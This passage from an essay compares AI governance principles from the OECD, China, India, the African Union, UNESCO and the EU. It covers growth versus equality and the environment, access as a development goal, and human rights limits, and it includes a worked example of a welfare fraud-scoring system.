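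Workplace experiments show more equal effects. Fan and Nguyen cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that an AI assistant made call-centre agents 15 per cent more productive on average and helped the less experienced agents most. They also cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang, who found that ChatGPT narrowed the gap in quality between weaker and stronger writers. These findings are compatible with the concentration index, because AI can help new call-centre agents catch up with experienced ones while programmers and managers pull further ahead of both.

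The $2.7 trillion is harder to reconcile with what firms report. Fan and Nguyen also cite surveys from four rich countries in which most firms had seen no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity so far. Saved time may not yet have become extra output, or the estimate may be too high. Claude estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and changing the scaling assumptions alone gives totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The sample also leaves out China and most corporate use, and people who choose Claude may have different jobs from users of other chatbots.

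Saved hours also don't show who benefits. Workers may go home early or earn more, or the employer may keep fewer of them because each gets more done. The Asset quotes early evidence of negative effects in call centres and outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines, in the same kind of work where the experiment found the largest gains for novices.

### Does growth crowd out the other aims?

Growth comes first in the heading of principle 1.1, and the reasons the OECD gives before its principles are often commercial. Governments want to preserve economic incentives to innovate. They value trustworthy AI partly because people will adopt it more readily, and they hope to turn trustworthiness "into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". A critic can argue that the principle includes equality and the environment mainly to make growth acceptable, and that growth will take priority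 when they conflict with it.

Recent practice gives this argument some support. Filippucci and colleagues recommend more data centres and a secure energy supply so that countries can adopt AI faster, but they acknowledge that their calculations leave out environmental limits on energy use. Short official statements of the goal can also omit the environment. In the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), the ministers' partnership on AI describes its mission as promoting AI that is safe and trustworthy and "promotes growth and well-being for all people". This sentence keeps the idea of inclusion but doesn't mention the planet.

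The OECD answers that its principles form a whole, so growth should not be read on its own. The growth has to be inclusive, and the text presents it as the result of reducing inequality and protecting nature. In its 2024 report, the organisation listed "unchecked rapid growth" among the reasons AI development needs to be environmentally responsible. Its economists can add that weak productivity growth has held back living standards in much of the OECD, and that governments need growth to pay for training and social protection.

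This is a good defence of the text, since a government that pursued growth regardless of the harm could not honestly claim to follow principle 1.1. It is less convincing as an account of governments' incentives, because the scores used to compare countries mostly rise with capacity and adoption. A minister who wants a better score on the OECD.AI Index can fund research and computing power, but no component of the index is designed to fall when all the gains go to a tenth of the population. Publishing median incomes and data centres' energy use next to the index would partly correct this, although statisticians would still have to work out how much of any change was due to AI.

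## Chinese and Indian documents: shared development as the goal

China and India were already writing their own AI principles when the G20 brought the OECD's ideas to them in June 2019. India's national strategy dates from 2018, and two sets of Chinese principles came out within a month of the OECD Recommendation. These documents often aim for AI to benefit a whole people or all countries, and treat access to AI as part of that goal.

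### Harmony, doing good and common well-being

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released the *Beijing AI Principles* in May 2019. An industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent backed them, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) noted that the State Council, China's cabinet, neither wrote nor endorsed the text, and criticised the principles as too general to help with real uses of AI.

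Under the first principle, "Do Good", AI should benefit all humankind and the environment and enhance "the well-being of society and ecology". A society's well-being could mean the total well-being of its members or something more, such as stability. A later principle, about individuals, is that developers should benefit as many people as possible, especially those they might otherwise neglect. This combines the Asilomar list's headcount standard with something like the ACM's priority for the less advantaged.

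Harmony describes a relationship, for example between people and machines or between countries, so a survey of life satisfaction would not measure it. Zeng Yi, the academy's director, told Xinhua that he hoped for "harmony and optimal symbiosis" among organisations and countries. His later talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), lists "Harmonious AI" as a separate school of thought, next to beneficial AI and human-centred AI.

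The national principles followed on 17 June 2019. A government-appointed expert committee wrote them, so they have more official weight. The central sentence of the Chinese original has a goal and a premise. The goal of AI development is to increase the common well-being of humankind, and the premise is to safeguard the security of society and respect people's rights and interests. The committee thus separated a success criterion from a constraint more clearly than most drafters do. English readers can easily miss this, because the translations vary:

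| Chinese term | Literal meaning | English versions |
|---|---|---|
| 和谐 (*héxié*) | harmony | "harmony" |
| 向善 (*xiàng shàn*) | towards the good | "for good" |
| 共同福祉 (*gòngtóng fúzhǐ*) | common well-being | "well-being", "common well-being" |
| 社会安全 (*shèhuì ānquán*) | security of society | "social security", "societal security" |
| 人类权益 (*rénlèi quányì*) | rights and interests of humankind | "human rights", "rights and interests of humanity" |

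The last term, which matters most, is not *rénquán*, the word Chinese lawyers normally use for human rights. China Daily's English text of the *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and the translation by Stanford's DigiChina (2019) nevertheless both use "human rights". When the Foreign Ministry reused the same Chinese clause in 2023, its English version had "the rights and interests of humanity". Human rights belong to each person, whereas the interests of humanity could outweigh those of one person.

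The committee also described shared development, asking developers to avoid monopolies over data and platforms and encouraging open and orderly competition. "Shared" here mostly means that many firms can take part. In other clauses the committee called for narrowing the gaps between regions and helping disadvantaged groups adapt, but it did not propose sharing out AI companies' profits.

In September 2021 the same committee issued its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which put the public interest first. The norms call for AI to improve people's livelihoods and strengthen their "sense of gain" and happiness. The last two are close to subjective well-being, so Sen's warning about relying on self-reports applies to them.

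### Equal rights for countries

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2023, applied the goal of shared development to relations between countries. It said that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The ministry supported open-source technology, help for developing countries and a larger role for them in governing AI. It opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which was probably aimed at American limits on chip exports. China has an obvious interest in this position, but so do poorer countries that can't make their own chips.

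These rights belong to countries. Suppose two countries can buy the same number of AI chips, and one government rents them cheaply to clinics and universities while the other gives them all to its security ministry. Their citizens would have unequal access even though the countries have equal access. The Initiative also asks suppliers to obey the laws of any country where they provide AI. Obeying a good consumer law protects people, but obeying a law that requires companies to hand over dissidents' messages puts them at risk.

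The Chinese government's *Plan of Action on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists "development orientation" among its principles, after respect for sovereignty and before safety. Wang and Zhang (2025), of Peking University, presented China's proposals that summer as an answer to the Global South's calls for a fair technological order.

### Ethics reviews in China

China's State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan referred only to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, a phrase that also appears in the preamble of the 2019 principles. Ministries have meanwhile turned this goal into a review procedure. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), ten government departments issued trial measures on ethics review on 3 April 2026, building on general rules for science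 from 2023. The measures apply to universities, research institutes, healthcare providers and companies that develop AI, according to MLex's *China rolls out first comprehensive AI ethics framework with review rules* (2026).

A company that wants to build a news recommendation model, for example, first submits the project to its own ethics committee or to an outside service centre. According to a translation by gmt8press (2026), the reviewers consider whether the work has scientific and social value, whether its aims would benefit human well-being and sustainable development, and whether the risks are reasonable.

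Because the model could influence public opinion, the company then needs a second review by outside experts. China Electronics News lists three kinds of project that need one:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for uses that carry risks to safety or health.

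Most organisations apply to local authorities, while central state-owned companies apply to the responsible ministry. The experts check the first opinion and reply within 30 days. The company's committee or the service centre makes the final decision based on their reply, and normally reviews the project again at least every six months.

This procedure is much firmer than the IEEE's well-being standard, which companies can ignore. Reviewers have to consider benefit as well as harm, as the Belmont Report's ethics committees did. But they judge the project's aims, and it is easier to show a sincere aim to improve well-being than to show an actual improvement. The first reviewers may also be colleagues of the people who want to build the system.

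Georgetown University's CSET, introducing its translation of the 2025 draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says the reviews also confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". A feed that spreads quack cures and one that spreads complaints about corrupt officials can both mobilise opinion. Reviewers concerned with readers' well-being would stop only the first, but reviewers concerned with social order might stop both.

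It is too early to know which concern dominates in practice. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the industry ministry was starting trials in selected regions. It listed algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, both harms to individuals, among the growing risks.

### India: from social goods to competitiveness

India's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (NITI Aayog, 2018) used the slogan "AI for All". It states that India's approach should be guided by "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth" (growth in revenue).

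NITI Aayog based its argument on externalities, the benefits of a product that its seller can't charge for. A firm might earn more by selling yield forecasts to 500 large estates than by advising 200,000 small farmers over the phone, even if the farmers' families and local markets gained far more in total. The firm would choose the estates, so the government has to take a leading role for the farmers to benefit. NITI Aayog selected five sectors for this purpose: healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport. It also wanted India to be a "garage" where developers would build solutions for other developing countries.

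Some of the aims would make fairly good indicators. The aims for agriculture were higher incomes for farmers, higher productivity and less waste, all of which statisticians can measure. But the document was a discussion paper, and NITI Aayog deliberately left out costs and details of execution.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a committee set up by India's electronics and IT ministry, state the goal as "inclusive development and global competitiveness", while addressing risks to individuals and society. This lists competitiveness alongside inclusion, whereas in 2018 NITI Aayog had put social goods ahead of revenue. The government's chief scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, kept the older emphasis in his preface, writing of "ensuring its benefits reach the last citizen". Like Asilomar's "all humanity", this is a more demanding standard than benefiting as many people as possible.

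The committee adapted seven principles, which it called sutras, from a report for India's central bank. One of them, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when all else is equal. Read strictly, it applies only to ties, which are rare. In practice, it may shift the burden of proof. Under the human rights test, a police force that wants face recognition has to justify it, but an official who follows this sutra may expect critics to show why the police should wait.

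The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage. Companies should obey existing laws, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain, and regulators should avoid compliance-heavy rules. The main priorities in the action plan include wider access to infrastructure and an Indian framework for assessing risks, but not a measure of who gains from AI.

### The New Delhi Declaration

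India promoted its goal internationally at the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto, which the official text translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The supporters include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the European Union.

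The New Delhi Declaration commits its signatories to very little. It describes voluntary projects, such as a charter on access to basic AI resources, a collection of AI applications that other countries can copy, and principles for retraining workers. The signatories mostly "take note" of these or "recognize" their importance, and they accepted no spending target, deadline or duty to report. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments" and reported that some who had hoped for a real shift in global governance left with mixed feelings.

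Access is nevertheless central to the declaration. Cheaper AI resources should enable "all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens". The declaration also calls affordable internet connections a prerequisite and supports training for workers and officials. In Sen's terms, connections and skills are conversion factors, which people need to turn a resource into a benefit. A free AI tutor, for example, does nothing for a child without electricity. The declaration is more realistic here than a promise to give AI to as many people as possible.

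The document does not mention human rights. Most European signatories are already bound by human rights treaties, so they gave nothing up by signing. The omission probably made it easier for so many rival governments to agree.

### The right to development

The emphasis on access reflects an older claim, the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986 with only the United States voting against. The right belongs to "every human person and all peoples", so a poor country could use it to demand fairer access to technology from rich ones, and a villager could use it to demand that her own government give her a share of the gains. China's 2023 Initiative and the New Delhi Declaration do not cite the 1986 declaration. Both support the poor country's demand, but the villager's is much harder to find in them.

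Neither text explicitly ranks development above civil liberties. The Initiative lists humanity's common values as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom, in that order, and the New Delhi signatories discussed development throughout without mentioning liberties. At a 1993 UN conference in Vienna, states including China and India accepted that a lack of development does not justify curtailing internationally recognised human rights. A government that read either text as permission to restrict rights until the country was richer would contradict that agreement.

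The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has much in common with the Chinese and Indian documents. Its subtitle refers to Africa's development and prosperity, and its first principle, "Local First", directs AI towards African problems such as food security and healthcare. The strategy warns of an "AI divide" within and between countries, and notes that only 30 nations had supercomputers in 2023. It takes inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being from the OECD and adds "cultural renaissance".

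The strategy is far more definite about rights. It says AI in Africa "will always uphold human dignity" and respect all the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the Universal Declaration. It lists unlawful surveillance of citizens as a risk. It also endorses *ubuntu*, an African ethic that it describes as respecting "collective community over individuality". The strategy therefore pursues a collective goal without weakening individual rights. It is still only a plan, which member states have until 2030 to carry out.

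### Harm to individuals and neglect of the poor

Critics worry that collective goals can be used to excuse harm to individuals. Suppose a city installs face-recognition cameras that prevent 2,000 thefts a year but lead the police to detain 30 innocent people. An official who puts the public interest first could call this a clear success. Chinese internet users have long joked that a deleted post has been "harmonised", which suggests that a goal like harmony can be used against people who disagree.

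The Chinese texts do contain protections for individuals. Respect for people's rights and interests is a premise of the 2019 principles, and the Beijing AI Principles call on developers to respect privacy, dignity and freedom "sufficiently". Under the 2021 norms, people can refuse an AI service or stop using it at any time, and no one may harm their lawful rights over their data. But the 2019 premise also includes the security of society, so the city could cite the same clause to defend its cameras. And if the norms protect only lawful rights, lawmakers can weaken the protection by changing the law.

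The legal protection available to someone detained because of a faulty match depends on institutions outside these documents. Indian courts, unlike Chinese courts, can strike down a law for violating the constitution, and in 2017 India's Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right. A person detained in India could rely on that ruling whatever the sutras say about innovation. The objection is therefore much stronger against China's texts than against India's.

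Defenders of these texts reply that drafters in rich countries worry about individual liberties and neglect poverty and unequal access. This criticism is mostly fair for the companies. OpenAI's Charter guarantees no minimum level of access, and a project can pass Google's net-benefit test even if a few owners take nearly all the gains. The criticism is less fair for the intergovernmental bodies, since the OECD lists reducing inequalities among its beneficial outcomes and UNESCO has clauses on low-income countries. The gap is certainly large, as Fan and Nguyen's estimates of the time saved by AI showed.

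That is a good reason to make access part of the goal, but it does not justify harming the 30 detained people, because a government can extend cheap AI to farmers and clinics without detaining anyone. A country may also gain access to AI without its poor gaining it, as Fan and Nguyen's concentration index for India suggests. The Indian government would need figures like theirs for each income group to know whether AI was reaching the last citizen, and the New Delhi Declaration does not commit any government to publishing them.

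## The UNESCO Recommendation: human rights, dignity and a flourishing environment

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, unanimously approved a set of AI principles, as UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) notes. UNESCO published them as the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). China and India thus accepted principles that protect human rights more firmly than their own AI documents do. The Recommendation's preamble mentions the 1986 declaration on the right to development.

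### Drafting and adoption

A group of 24 independent experts wrote the first version in six weeks in the spring of 2020. A consultation that summer produced more than 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the experts' revised version from September. Government delegates then negotiated the text in 2021. Three clauses changed in revealing ways after UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated May:

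| Clause | May 2020 | September 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI should work for | the good of humanity, individuals, societies and the environment | adds ecosystems, and preventing harm | adds peaceful use |
| Whose quality of life should improve | "every human being" | "every human being" | "human beings" |
| Limit on AI methods | no "excessive" infringement of the document's values | no infringement of those values | no infringement, and no violation of human rights |

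The experts added the prevention of harm (non-maleficence) alongside beneficence, so a developer can't meet the aim just by doing more good than harm. They also made the limit on methods stricter, because under the May wording a government could have defended a breach as moderate. But changing "every human being" to "human beings" made the aim less strict, because an AI system can meet the final wording without improving everyone's life.

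UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records what the governments argued about. Iran and Russia wanted to delete the phrase "precedence of human rights" from paragraph 65, but the other delegates kept it. Iran also wanted a reference to unilateral coercive measures, such as sanctions. Most states rejected this, but China included such a reference in its own Initiative two years later. Russia got the words "on a voluntary basis" added to the request that states apply the Recommendation. Iran and others pressed for the mention of the right to development.

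The United States took part only as an observer, because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023, but two years later the State Department announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. The department objected to Palestine's membership and to UNESCO's focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which it called a "globalist, ideological agenda". The Recommendation refers to those goals repeatedly. The departure doesn't change American companies' legal duties, because the Recommendation creates none. But UNESCO will lose about 8 per cent of its budget, and the United States, home to many leading AI companies, will have no vote on a revision.

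### The environment as a beneficiary

In paragraph 5 of the final text, the aim is to make AI work for "the good of humanity, individuals, societies and the environment and ecosystems". Listing individuals separately is useful because humanity or a society can gain while some of its members lose. For example, the delivery company's route-planning system benefited its town overall but not the 200 drivers.

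The same list includes the environment as something that AI should benefit, not only as a resource for people. Suppose a data centre draws cooling water from a remote lake where nobody fishes or swims, and the fish die. Perhaps no person is worse off, so a criterion of human well-being gives little reason to object. Under paragraph 17, ecosystems should themselves flourish, so the loss of the fish counts against the data centre. Valuing ecosystems for their own sake partly fills the gap that Tasioulas saw in ethical frameworks based only on human rights. The paragraph also includes a more practical reason to protect ecosystems, which is that people and other living beings depend on them, but that alone might not justify protecting a lake that nobody uses.

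The UNESCO Recommendation protects the environment less strongly than it protects people. Under paragraph 86, states should ensure that developers favour methods that need less data and energy, and AI should not be used where it does "disproportionate" damage to the environment. A system that kills the fish in a lake could therefore be justified if it were useful enough.

### Dignity and an open definition of quality of life

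Paragraph 13 bases human rights on the "inviolable and inherent dignity of every human", meaning a worth that is equal for everyone. Paragraph 15 applies this to people who receive care. AI can help look after children or people who are ill, but carers and developers should never treat them as objects. Under paragraph 16, governments and companies must respect, protect and promote human rights. Lawyers normally say "respect, protect and fulfil". "Promote" is weaker, because a government could promote the right to education with a poster campaign but needs schools and teachers to fulfil it.

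Under paragraph 14, AI should enhance people's quality of life. "Individuals or groups" may define a good quality of life for themselves, provided that their definition does not violate human rights, fundamental freedoms or dignity, a limit that is the same for everyone.

Suppose a care home offers its residents AI sensors that detect falls. One resident wants them in every room of her flat because she is afraid of lying injured overnight. Her neighbour would rather risk a fall than have a machine watch him. Each can decide what quality of life means for them, so the home should install the sensors in her flat and not in his. But the manager can't decide for everyone that quality of life means fewer falls and lock residents in their flats to prevent them, because that would violate their right to liberty.

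This approach avoids much of the paternalism that critics see in benchmarks such as Gloo's, which scores faith, but it makes progress hard to measure. If one resident's life improves with more monitoring and another's with less, a health ministry can't use a single indicator for both. It could ask residents whether their lives have improved by their own standards, but this raises Sen's worry again that people in deprivation learn to expect little. The fixed limit helps, since a child has a right to education even if her parents never expected her to go to school.

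The phrase "individuals or groups" is also hard to apply when members of a group disagree. Suppose a village council sees social media as a threat to the village's way of life and wants an AI filter to block it completely, but a young woman there wants access. The human rights limit probably settles this case in her favour, since the filter restricts her right to seek and receive information. If the council only wants the village's own app to go quiet on rest days, no right is obviously at stake, and paragraph 14 gives no rule for choosing between her definition of quality of life and the council's.

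The May 2020 draft instead accepted a person's definition as long as nobody suffered physical or mental harm. A runner who wants an AI coach to train her to the point of injury would have failed that condition, though she violates nobody's rights. But the final paragraph also opens with a general statement that AI should not harm anyone, so the coach's developer might still hesitate. According to UNESCO, delegates debated the wording on harm at length before approving it unchanged.

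### When values conflict

The Recommendation has four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. This long list does not seem to rank its items, since paragraph 140 describes the values and principles as "complementary and interrelated". A minister who wants to approve a project and an opponent who wants to stop it can usually each find a value that supports their position.

The experts' September 2020 draft described "inevitable trade-offs" between values, which people were to resolve without compromising any value. That is impossible, because a trade-off always compromises something. Paragraph 11 of the final text is better. When values are in tension, officials should assess the particular case, consider proportionality and comply with human rights. Any limit on a right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate, which is similar to the test courts already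 use in human rights cases.

The best reply to the objection is therefore that the Recommendation does rank human rights above the other values. Most of the evidence is in the wording. Human rights "must" be respected, whereas ecosystems "should" flourish and quality of life "should" improve. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should prohibit a system that would violate human rights obligations, however useful it is. Under paragraph 65, states should take account of local customs and religious traditions, but with due regard to the precedence of human rights. The negotiations also support this reading. The delegates insisted that human rights law was the most important source, with ethical values as guidance, and Iran and Russia are unlikely to have tried to delete a phrase that had no effect.

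This reply works when a right conflicts with something else, but not when two rights conflict, as privacy and freedom of expression often do, because paragraph 13 treats human rights as indivisible. It also doesn't help when neither side involves a right. Suppose a library can choose a large AI model that handles forty local languages or a small one that handles five and uses a tenth of the electricity. Inclusiveness is a reason to choose the large model and protecting the environment is a reason to choose the small one, so the library has to decide for itself.

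### A fraud score for 100,000 people

Paragraph 26 is the closest thing in the Recommendation to a test for a particular system. Anyone who chooses an AI method should justify it in three ways:

- It is appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim.
- It does not infringe the document's basic values and, in particular, does not violate human rights.
- It suits the context and has rigorous scientific foundations.

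Under the UNESCO Recommendation, a human should make the final decision when it is hard to reverse or could be a matter of life and death. The Recommendation also rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

Suppose a government uses AI to score 100,000 benefit claimants for signs of fraud, and 1 per cent of them are committing fraud. The system flags 80 per cent of the fraudsters, but also 5 per cent of the honest claimants.

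| Claimants | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The system is right about 95 per cent of honest claimants, yet only 14 per cent of the people it flags are guilty, because there are 99 honest claimants for every fraudster.

Under paragraph 26, preventing fraud is a legitimate aim for this system. But if the software counts ethnic origin against a claimant, it discriminates, and the government has to reject it however much fraud it finds. If the supplier has never tested the software and can't produce figures like those in the table, the software's scientific foundations are not rigorous. If a family could lose its home when payments stop, an official should make the final decision.

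Proportionality requires more judgement, because it depends on what happens to the 4,950 innocent people. If an official phones them and asks for a bank statement, many people would accept that. The error rates are the same if the government instead stops their payments of €200 a week for six weeks while it investigates, but honest claimants then go without €5.9 million in total, even if they get it back later. If each detected fraudster would have taken another €3,000, the system saves €2.4 million.

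Officials also have to consider the alternatives, since under paragraph 25 the use of AI should not exceed what is necessary. Random checks would be much worse, because officials would have to investigate about 80,000 people to catch 800 fraudsters. But suppose that comparing claims with tax records would catch 600 fraudsters and flag 500 honest people. The AI system catches 200 more fraudsters but flags 4,450 more honest people, or about 22 for each extra fraudster. Unlike Google's net-benefit test, paragraph 26 in effect calls for this comparison, but it contains no figure or rule for deciding whether 22 is too many.

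Discrimination is harder to judge when the software doesn't use ethnic origin directly. Suppose 9,000 of the honest claimants belong to a minority, and the system flags 20 per cent of them but only 3.5 per cent of the other 90,000. The overall rate is still 5 per cent. Such a difference can amount to discrimination under international law if the government can't justify it. Under paragraph 29, developers should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory outcomes, but they and the claimants may disagree about which efforts are reasonable.

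The final human decision could also be a formality. An official who spent one minute on each flag would finish all 5,750 in about twelve working days without checking much. Other paragraphs of the Recommendation offer some protection. Claimants should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and ask a named member of staff to review and correct it. The government should also have an oversight body monitor the system's effects, because UNESCO lists welfare among the areas that are sensitive for human rights.

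### Assessing countries and systems

In December 2022, UNESCO launched two tools in Prague for applying the Recommendation. One of them, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, is for countries. ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* describes it as a test of whether a country's laws and policies are adequate and whether its officials and institutions have the necessary technical capacity. The assessment also covers society and culture, science and education, and the economy and infrastructure, and it includes a national consultation.

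The Ethical Impact Assessment is for individual AI systems. To use it, the agency with the fraud score would list the likely benefits and risks, examine the effects on claimants' rights and the environment, and involve the people affected. It would also arrange an outside review, publish the assessment where appropriate and keep monitoring the system. The agency would probably have to write down the figure of 4,950 before anyone lost a payment. But states use the tool voluntarily, whereas EU law requires some public bodies to assess effects on fundamental rights. During the negotiations, Russia argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job and wanted both tools available only on request. The text already limited UNESCO's help to "interested" states.

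The readiness assessment has spread much further than the impact assessment. UNESCO (2025) reported that over 70 countries were carrying out a readiness assessment, while ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gave a figure of nearly 60. Both totals include countries that have not finished. Kazakhstan is among those that have started since, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). The impact assessment was still at the pilot stage in 2025, as part of an EU-funded project in 18 countries, so there is little evidence yet on whether it leads anyone to change or abandon a system.

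The published readiness results mostly describe the conditions under which people could benefit from AI. In Kenya, 17 per cent of rural people had internet access, compared with 44 per cent of urban people. In South Africa, 15 per cent of people had basic computing skills, about a third of the global average. The Senegalese assessment described a problem in the AI systems themselves: farming tools developed with data only from urban, French-speaking areas did not work reliably in the countryside or in local languages. These findings can help governments, especially those that want to reach the people they usually miss, but they don't show whether AI has improved anyone's quality of life or how often it has violated anyone's rights.

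Good laws are also limited evidence that a country respects rights. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the country's rules on data protection, cybersecurity and AI improved its position in regional readiness indicators. UNESCO produced that assessment with the government's AI agency. But El Salvador's police and army have arrested more than 80,000 people, many without a warrant, under emergency powers first declared in 2022.

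### What governments did next

Chile offers the best evidence that the readiness assessment is useful. According to indicelatam.cl, it was the first country to publish a final report, and the process took less than a year. The assessors found that ministries coordinated poorly on data and knew little about AI's effects on vulnerable groups. Their recommendations included laws on data protection and cybersecurity. In 2024 Chile passed both laws, updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress.

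UNESCO's assessment may have helped with the policy and the AI bill, since UNESCO designed its recommendations for the policy update. It deserves little credit for the other two laws, because both bills were already before Congress when UNESCO launched the tool. Elsewhere it is mostly too early to tell. According to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), the assessors in Cambodia found fragmented institutions and no finished national AI strategy, while laws on data protection and cybersecurity were still in preparation. India launched its report only in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*.

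Policies that follow such reports may not be implemented. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, from the EU-Africa Chamber, reports that the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases where a country had an active framework, and in 45 per cent of such cases in the Global South. The index does not test UNESCO's tools, but it covers the kind of national framework they are supposed to produce.

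UNESCO held its fourth forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026, and putting principles into practice was still on the agenda. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that the head of Saudi Arabia's AI authority called for common principles, with policies tailored to each country's priorities and culture. Paragraph 65 of the Recommendation allows such differences only with due regard to the precedence of human rights.

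## European guidelines and law: from human-centred AI to fundamental rights

UNESCO's member states apply its Recommendation voluntarily, whereas European lawmakers have turned some of the same ideas into legal duties. This began with voluntary guidelines from 52 experts whom the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed in 2018. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) describes the group as independent. The group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

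### Flourishing as the aim, rights as the basis

The experts described AI as "a promising means to increase human flourishing", not an end in itself. They called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. To work out what "ethical" requires, they derived four principles from rights in the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as dignity, freedom and equality. The principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision). The experts then turned these principles into seven practical requirements and a list of questions for developers. For example, the right to non-discrimination supports the principle of fairness, which leads to a requirement to avoid unfair bias and a question about whether developers have tested for it.

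The campaign group Access Now approved of this derivation. In *Algorithmic accountability*, the group points out that people disagree about ethical standards, and that basing ethics on human rights avoids much of this problem. The group also mentions that guidelines are always voluntary, a problem that basing them on human rights does not solve.

The December draft had a fifth principle, beneficence, with the slogan "Do good". The experts dropped it from the final list but kept benefit in the stated aim and in a requirement on societal and environmental well-being. The guidelines therefore aim for flourishing, but most of what developers have to check concerns rights and harm. A translation app that keeps its users' data private and treats every language fairly could pass most of these checks even if hardly anyone found it useful.

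The experts allowed developers to trade off some principles against each other if they documented their reasons, but regarded human dignity as absolute. They also wanted a system's overall benefits to substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals, which is close to Google's net-benefit test. Under the guidelines, however, a developer who passes that test must still respect fundamental rights.

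Where a system might harm fundamental rights, the experts wanted an assessment of its effects before development began. More than 350 participants tested the list of questions in the second half of 2019, and the group published a revised version in July 2020. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) reports that stakeholders welcomed the voluntary guidelines as practical.

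### What the AI Act kept

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, orders its aims differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 1*, the Act's purpose is to make the EU's internal market work better and encourage people to adopt "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while ensuring "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. Flourishing does not appear in this article, but an introductory recital still gives human well-being as AI's ultimate aim. The recital helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties.

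Article 1 of the AI Act lists the market first partly for legal reasons. The EU has no general power to legislate on human rights, but it can harmonise the rules for products sold across borders. Rights still work more like a constraint than growth or innovation does, because protecting them is a condition under which the EU promotes AI. The article requires "a high level of protection", which does not guarantee that nobody's rights will suffer. Developers of high-risk systems must reduce the risks until those that remain are acceptable.

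The Act's outright bans are stricter. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to ban AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a justification similar to the human rights test for face recognition, because a ban on software also restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions, not cartoons. The maker of a general image tool must take reasonable and adequate precautions against misuse, but does not break the law just because one user gets around them.

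### Who must assess the effects on rights

The experts' idea of a rights assessment became Article 27 of the Act. The duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, because the same software can have very different effects in different places. It covers three groups:

- public bodies that use AI for most of the purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, education, welfare benefits and policing
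- private organisations that do so while providing public services, which the European Commission's *Recital 96* links to areas such as healthcare, social services and housing
- banks, insurers and others that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

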